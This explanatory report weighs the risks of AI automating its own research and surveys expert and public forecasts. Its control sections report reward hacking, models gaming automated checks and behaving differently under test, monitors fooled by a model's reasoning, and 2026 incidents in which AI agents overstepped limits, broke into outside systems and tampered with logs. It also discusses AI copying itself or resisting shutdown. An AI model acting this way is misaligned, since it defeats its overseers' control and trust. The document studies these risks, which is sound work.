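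Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, refused to sign the letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he agrees that AI will transform the economy but doubts that it will do so by 2030. He points out that unemployment among younger workers is fairly low, that software job postings have risen recently, and that firms adopting AI are adding workers faster than other firms. The hiring comparison is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI and may also take business from rivals that then cut staff.

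Other critics object mostly to the word "steer". Henderson, in *This is something*, accepts the statement's claims about AI's power and possible effects, but thinks steering sounds like government control. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution said he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine. Smith argues that steering is nearly impossible, because inventors rarely know whether businesses will use an invention to help workers or replace them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, and Hinton was wrong about radiologists. Acemoglu replies that AI companies have already chosen a direction by trying to build machines that can do everything people do.

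Smith's objection is strong against having a panel of experts decide which inventions to encourage. It is much weaker against preparing to help people who lose their jobs, because that does not require predicting the effects of each invention. In his own version of the statement, McAfee calls for building the ability to respond quickly.

That ability takes time to build. In the invented example, if the economy's capacity to absorb people doubles before the two-year wave of losses begins, the damage is limited to 15 million worker-years. If the government waits until the queue is obvious, and the extra capacity arrives only at the end of the third year, the damage is about 28 million. But waiting also lets the government learn more about which occupations need people. Training millions of workers too early could prepare them for jobs that AI takes over next.

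## How rapid progress could weaken human control and checks on power

A government that reacts late to job losses can still help people afterwards, but some other dangers of AI leave less room for late correction. Chan and colleagues name three that an intelligence explosion would make worse. In each case, AI speeds up the danger more than the response. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, people could lose oversight of systems they no longer build themselves, and one state or company could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it.

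### Attack and defence

A technology that makes attacks easier is dangerous even if it arrives slowly. Rapid progress adds to the danger if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally. Once someone releases the virus, it copies and spreads itself, but people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

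Faster design would do little to speed up some vaccines. Scientists can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Nearly all the remaining delay comes from testing, production and delivery.

Suppose a weapon takes 24 months to design, while the defence against it takes 12 months to design and 12 to make and deliver. If work on both starts at the same time, they are ready together. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only the design work.

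| Speed of design | Weapon ready | Defence ready | Time without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 24 months | none |
| 2 times faster | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 10 times faster | 2.4 months | 13.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 100 times faster | 0.2 months | 12.1 months | 11.9 months |

The time without a defence never exceeds the 12 months that delivery takes, so once design is fast, quicker delivery helps far more than even faster design. The example also understates how hard an attack is, since attackers need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a design. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report from the research organisation RAND that recommends cutting off access to such materials. The report's lead author said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most dangerous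 thresholds.

In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in simple models that growing investment on both sides first favours attack and later favours defence. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attack succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the success rate falls back to about 10 per cent, because the defender has found nearly every flaw.

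Rapid progress could therefore help defenders by shortening the dangerous middle period. But after a flaw is found, systems remain vulnerable until someone installs the fix, and a hospital with two computer technicians may take months to do so.

### Systems that people no longer build

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It can arise because developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a program rewarded for having as few unwatered tomato plants in view as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. A program can also learn an unintended goal when the rewards do match what developers want. One program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys as a goal in itself, and ignored the chests when keys were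 plentiful.

People can catch such faults in a simple program by watching it. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over AI development, people lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them.

A flaw could then pass from one generation to the next. Suppose a system has learned to treat work as finished once it passes the automatic checks, even if the work is wrong. Its developers ask it to write its successor's training exercises and the rules for marking them. Those rules reward work that passes checks, so the successor learns the same habit and is better at passing them. By the third generation, people judge the system largely by evidence its flawed predecessors produced. Chan and colleagues also consider a worse case, in which a misaligned system deliberately "poisons" the development of its successors.

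Human control could weaken even without an acceleration. For years, companies have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Faster progress leaves less time to find flaws. If an audit takes three months and the company builds one generation a year, the auditors can finish before the next system exists. If the company builds one every month, three more generations appear before they finish, and they have to start again on more capable systems.

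Outsiders might not know this was happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that progress could accelerate inside AI laboratories before the economy changes much. People who expect a gradual acceleration reply that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. That seems to be happening already, since METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. Outsiders have therefore had some warning, but only because a company gave evaluators access.

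One remedy is to have AI check AI, but Chan and colleagues say that doing this reliably is an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. One difficulty is that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

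Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop it. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. But they caution that a widening gap does not prove that people have lost control, because the safeguards may have had a large margin to begin with, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Fast progress is therefore a reason to keep checking whether safeguards still work.

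### The incidents of 2026

Several AI systems acted outside their assigned limits in 2026. In the most striking case that Chan and colleagues describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately instead coordinated, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The company had not found misalignment this serious in its testing before release. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic,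 most of them with no known real-world harm.

These incidents are good evidence that companies have imperfect control over today's systems and can misjudge how they will behave, but much weaker evidence about far more capable systems. In the cases Anthropic reported, the exercises called for an attack, the usual safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models internet access they had been told they did not have. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. Even OpenAI's agents, which tried to tamper with records, had started from an assigned task, and cheating on a task is very different from trying to take over a country. More capable systems might respect their limits better, or might break them in ways nobody notices.

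Anthropic's follow-up tests offer some support for both possibilities. In a simulation that recreated elements of the incidents, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. But one kind of AI monitor would have missed the worst incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. Other monitors would have caught it.

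### How a lead of months could become overwhelming

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first country or company to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. If two companies follow the same path three months apart and efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's AI is always about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If progress instead accelerates as in Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the leader stays three months ahead, but its efficiency advantage keeps growing.

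| Months since the leader fully automated its research | Leader's advantage, steady progress | Leader's advantage, accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 16 | 1.6-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 17 | 1.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 18 | 1.6-fold | 35-fold |

The last rows are the least realistic, because the equation reaches infinity a month later. The advantage would also be temporary, because the rival would catch up within three months once the leader's progress levelled off. To gain lasting power, the leader would have to use its advantage before the rival caught up, for example by disabling the rival's project.

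Chan and colleagues argue that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. A similar danger exists within countries. A president who wants to ignore a court or cancel an election needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. If AI does their jobs, fewer people are able to refuse. This would be dangerous even if AI took decades to replace them, but courts and parliaments would have time to write new rules. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, since a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a tyrant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

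### Why rivals might strike first

A country that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can act while its forces still match the rival's, or wait and lose that parity. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Any state that tried to monopolise advanced AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state could expect to succeed. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would have to guess when the other was about to become unstoppable, and each would have a reason to reach that point before it was attacked.

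Even a shared fear of disaster might not slow the race to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a country that holds back does not make disaster any less likely, because its rival goes ahead. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country can avoid war by holding back, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to wait.

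Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cause each country a loss of 1,000, whichever of them builds the AI. If each country assumes that its rival will build, it has an expected loss of 100 whether it builds or waits, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. But if there were a 50 per cent chance that one country's restraint would lead the other to hold back too, waiting would cut the expected loss to 50, and a large enough loss from the disaster would outweigh the prize. The model's bleak conclusion therefore depends as much on distrust between the countries as on the technology.

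There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that countries can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack on a nuclear arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a country would still have to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

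These objections are more reassuring about domination than about war, because a government might attack if it merely believed it was about to lose its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computer research, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that China and the United States are already at odds over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

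### From fast progress to extinction

Fast progress alone does not imply human extinction. Thorstad examines a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that has six premises:

1. Powerful AI systems that can plan and act become feasible.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive to use.
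4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power over people.
5. They end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe.

An intelligence explosion would make powerful systems arrive sooner and leave less time to align them, but it would not make the argument's other premises true. The full argument ends with people permanently losing power, so a further argument is needed to conclude that they would go extinct.

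The argument depends on the assumption that a very intelligent system need not be good. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with the Kantian tradition, which holds that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a system might recognise what is right and still not do it. Even without hating anyone, it could harm people as a side effect, for example by using up resources they need.

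The argument also requires severe misalignment. Thorstad notes that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He thinks current models understand human values too well to make monstrous mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because models do not always act on the principles they state. Anthropic reports that one of its models justified joining a price-fixing scheme in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Still, price-fixing is far less serious than the indifference to human life that the argument requires.

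People usually expect AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued that misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, often because it would develop subgoals such as acquiring resources. Thorstad answers that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His answer applies to an AI only if it has similar scruples, so much of this dispute is about how badly training could go wrong.

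An AI system seeking power would need resources, authority and access to physical systems, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that intelligence alone does not provide these. People might provide them, however, because an AI is more useful if it can spend money and run machinery. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could also copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to switch it off. That is plausible for a system as far beyond human ability as they imagine, but a weaker one might try and fail, which would warn people of the danger.

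Killing everyone would be even harder. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND reports that his team looked for ways AI could do it and concluded that even the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases, but thought either would be immensely difficult. The AI would need to set out to cause extinction, control key physical systems, get people to help it and hide it, and keep operating after society collapsed.

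The last two requirements matter less if people have already lost control permanently, since the system would not need to hide or hurry. The study is therefore stronger evidence against sudden extinction than against slow extinction. It is not evidence against permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki point out could leave people alive and even prosperous.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario can also understate the danger. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who prefer to map many separate paths to catastrophe. Five independent paths with a 3 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 14 per cent. But most of these paths are not independent. If severe misalignment proves easy to prevent, for instance, every path that relies on it becomes less likely.

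### Whether the response could speed up too

AI could also speed up AI safety research. It has already done well on one safety problem with a clear scoring rule, but it still seems worse at finding out why a complex system fails, which is a large part of the work. If AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research only five times faster, safety falls behind unless companies move people and chips from capability research to safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people can't leave every problem to future AI, because some will arise before AI can solve them.

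Chan and colleagues concede that AI may become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time. They also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. These delays would slow the arrival of new weapons but do little to stop a system already good at breaking into computers.

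The spread of technology could help preserve the balance of power. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month delay keeps rivals fairly close while progress is steady, but it could leave them far behind late in an acceleration. Wider access also gives more people the means to do harm. Axios notes, for example, that AI increases the number of people who might be able to make a biological weapon. Restricting the most capable models to a few companies would make such an attack less likely, but it would also give those companies more power.

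## What experts and the public expect

Nobody has measured several of the numbers that determine whether AI progress will accelerate, and people usually turn to experts when they lack measurements. Expert judgement works well in fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters make many similar predictions and quickly see the results. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so a researcher can be very good at building AI without being good at predicting where it leads.

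### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of what AI researchers think about the feedback loop, but its sample is small. Of the 182 researchers invited to an interview, 25 accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked for other firms or nonprofits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and how to respond to the risks.

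Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers worse by bringing them sooner, and 17 feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power, and six the loss of jobs or of human relevance. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. At least 11 therefore saw automated AI research as a severe risk while doubting explosive growth, which makes sense if a large speed-up is dangerous even when it falls short of an explosion.

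Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. University researchers more often expected major obstacles, especially in coming up with original ideas and recognising the good ones. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved false. They also discussed the subject regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement. One doctoral student said raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

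The people closest to the technology are the most convinced, possibly because they have better information. But believers may also be more likely to leave universities for AI companies, and companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews don't show which of these explanations are correct.

Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations, and people who think the subject silly may have been less likely to take part. The counts are also rough. The paper's summary reports that 17 of 25 participants expect companies or governments to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use, but the detailed results give half of the 20 who answered clearly. The definitions were loose too, since participants could count any AI that contributes meaningfully to building leading models as automating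 AI research, which today's coding agents already do. The study is good evidence of how researchers reason, but it doesn't reliably show how many hold each view.

### How the wording changes the answer

Large surveys have the opposite problem, since they reach thousands of people but collect little detail from each. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It presented some of them with the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of this group gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The argument's conclusion is stronger than an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, because it covers all technology. The survey also predates most of the automation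 that AI companies have since reported.

The same survey shows how unstable such answers are. One group's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and its combined forecast did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later.

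Wording can also affect who answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared for humanity's survival. Half of those who responded put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent or more.

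UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Existential threats did not dominate the answers. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can think there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

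Forecasting panels define events more carefully. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median respondent in each group gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

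| Who answered | What had to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AGI as defined above, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI as defined above, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 |
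| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 |
| General public, 2026 | AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 |

The median of 2050 applies only if it happens before 2100. The experts give an 80 per cent chance that it happens at all, and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, which together imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. They also put a quarter of the conditional probability before the end of 2039. Even with a median of 2050, then, their answers imply about a 20 per cent chance within 13 years.

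The loop could begin before AGI of this kind exists, because it requires only AI that can do AI research. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the invention of agriculture, so some of them evidently expect enormous effects without AGI as the panel defines it.

The panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as predicting when it will exist. The distinction is worth making because the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report on the panel after readers noticed an error about a similarly framed question.

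Few surveys directly cover the acceleration of AI research, and those that do tend to be very small. For example, a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the same institute included eight experts and ten superforecasters.

### Early failures and late surprises

AI researchers have a long history of expecting too much. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. Both were badly wrong, and university researchers still remember the embarrassment.

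By 2009 the profession had become cautious. An AAAI panel chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. Horvitz has since co-authored Chan and colleagues' warning, which has 22 authors. Anyone who cites the panel today should mention this, although it doesn't prove the panel wrong, since no intelligence explosion has happened.

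The main predictions of the two best-known Singularity forecasters, Vinge and Kurzweil, can't be judged yet. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a window with four years left. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Some of his nearer-term forecasts failed, including his 1999 prediction that people would create most text by dictation in 2009. His date for human-level AI looks much less eccentric now that more people agree with it, but their agreement doesn't make it correct.

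Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

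Forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a breakthrough like this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

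Other reviews of past forecasts found them more accurate, or found that optimists had expected progress too soon. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were close. On FrontierMath, for instance, forecasters expected 40 per cent and AI scored 40.7. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions that 352 researchers made in 2016 and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace of progress about right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The four failures include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by then. The sample is very small, and the site selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the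 boldest.

Amodei's prediction missed its deadline, but Anthropic's leaders say that Claude now writes about that share of the company's own code. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months if a company leader says it will happen in six.

Forecasters have recently underestimated what AI can do on tests, but most of them were right that it would not yet have large effects on output and employment, as Todd acknowledges. His results therefore support taking fast progress in AI seriously, but they give much less support to forecasts of a sudden economic transformation. None of the tests he scored measures whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

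### A believer and a sceptic

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his estimate for human-level AI centred on 2028. He has stayed close to that date, while other people have often moved theirs. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is far more doubtful. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that systems that rewrite their own code or discover new algorithms do not by themselves show general intelligence accelerating under its own power.

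Legg and Klainerman could both be right, because AI might match people at most mental work in 2028 without improving itself any faster as a result. Legg gave a date, so his forecast can soon be checked, but Klainerman's point is about the strength of today's evidence, and no particular event would refute it. Sceptics who make definite predictions can be wrong too. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the breakthroughs in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

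Individual estimates of the probability of extinction are even harder to compare. Klainerman lists two from AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the two would be meaningless because they estimate different things.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

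AI companies can benefit from both alarm and reassurance. A product that might transform the world is worth investing in, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more than large firms. But a company that wants to avoid regulation, or to keep customers who dislike danger, has reason to play down the risks. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the organisers of a survey of AI researchers, who complained that a few powerful people, including some leaders of AI companies, were drowning out a wide range of views.

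If people have an interest in what they say, that is a reason to give their testimony less weight, not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If company leaders would warn about it 90 per cent of the time when it is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, their warning alone should raise your estimate only to 27 per cent. If employees would warn about it 30 per cent of the time when it is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, because speaking up could be risky for them, their warning alone should raise your estimate to 43 per cent.

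The closest real example of testimony against interest is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They see a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing it. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Their interests are mixed, though, because a slowdown that bound every company could also protect the leading ones, and some signatories are senior executives.

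Critics and campaigners have interests as well. When the Forecasting Research Institute described superforecasters as bullish about AI's forecasting ability, Good Judgment, a business built on human superforecasters, published a rebuttal, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Most national security experts in that survey put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. Academics who have spent years calling AI overhyped have reputations to protect. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and readers can check Good Judgment's complaint against the full report.

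Field argues in *The Attack Surface* that companies have every incentive to exaggerate, but that it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improving AI as promotion. That seems right, mainly because the concern now extends well beyond company leaders. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

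### What the public worries about

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Most Democrats and most Republicans said too fast, though the share was higher among Democrats.

The size of the majority depends on the question. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 and found majorities ranging from 55 to 77 per cent, with both extremes from the same month. CBS News asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research, and 55 per cent said slow down or stop. Quinnipiac University offered slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated" as options, and 77 per cent chose one of them.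 The added condition makes a pause sound temporary and reasonable, which probably explains much of the gap.

In an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans, 64 per cent worried about AI taking jobs, more than chose any other harm from a list of 20, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Far more respondents worried about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to manage what they build.

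Yet the fear of losing control is widespread when pollsters ask about it directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and a similar share wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The Anthropic results came out in June, before the companies disclosed most of that year's break-ins by AI agents. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the polls' questions differ too much to be sure.

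Polls like these are poor evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, since few respondents can have studied the question. They are better evidence of what people want to protect, and the public doesn't see protecting jobs and keeping humans in control as competing goals.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than US adults do. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 other adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. More than half of staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. When entered into an economic model, people's answers implied US growth in 2030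 of 17.1 per cent for the median member of staff and 5.4 per cent for the median adult. Even the public's figure is more than twice the growth rate of recent years.

Staff have more experience of what AI can do, but they also chose to work for an AI company, and much of their work is the kind AI does best. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs. If so, better evidence about AI's abilities could bring their views closer together, and it may make the public more worried about work.

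## How likely a danger must be to deserve public concern

Nobody has a reliable probability for an intelligence explosion or for the harm it might do. People can still decide what to do, because they often prepare for things that probably won't happen. A family insures its house against fire although most houses never burn down. Preparing for a danger is worthwhile if

probability × loss × share of the loss that preparation avoids > cost of preparing

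Suppose a government could spend $1 billion preparing for a danger that would cause a $1 trillion loss, and that preparing would avoid a tenth of the loss. Preparation would save $100 billion if the danger is real, so the government should spend the money if the probability of the danger is above 1 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how well the preparation works.

| Share of the loss avoided | Probability above which preparing is worthwhile |
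|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | never |

A danger can therefore be both likely and terrible without justifying a particular programme. Preparation can also do harm. Suppose it involves emergency powers, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a government abuses them and does harm valued at 200. This expected harm adds 2 to the cost of preparing and raises the threshold in the first example from 1 to 3 per cent. If a government prepares by racing to build the most powerful AI first, and its rivals cut corners to keep up, the expected loss grows, so a higher probability of danger is a stronger reason not to prepare in that way.

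### Why modest odds can be enough

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth thinking about what form it might take and whether people could influence the outcome. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His argument depends on how large the consequences could be, such as a cure for all known diseases or the end of the human race. He was also calling only for thought, which takes few resources.

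Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, states that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on those who want to dismiss a catastrophe than on those who warn of one. Emergency rooms similarly investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack would be much worse.

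Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

Very low risk estimates deserve suspicion because the analysis behind them may be wrong, as Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, or ten thousand times the original estimate. Anyone who dismisses an intelligence explosion because of a single obstacle has to allow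 for the chance that the obstacle is weaker than it looks.

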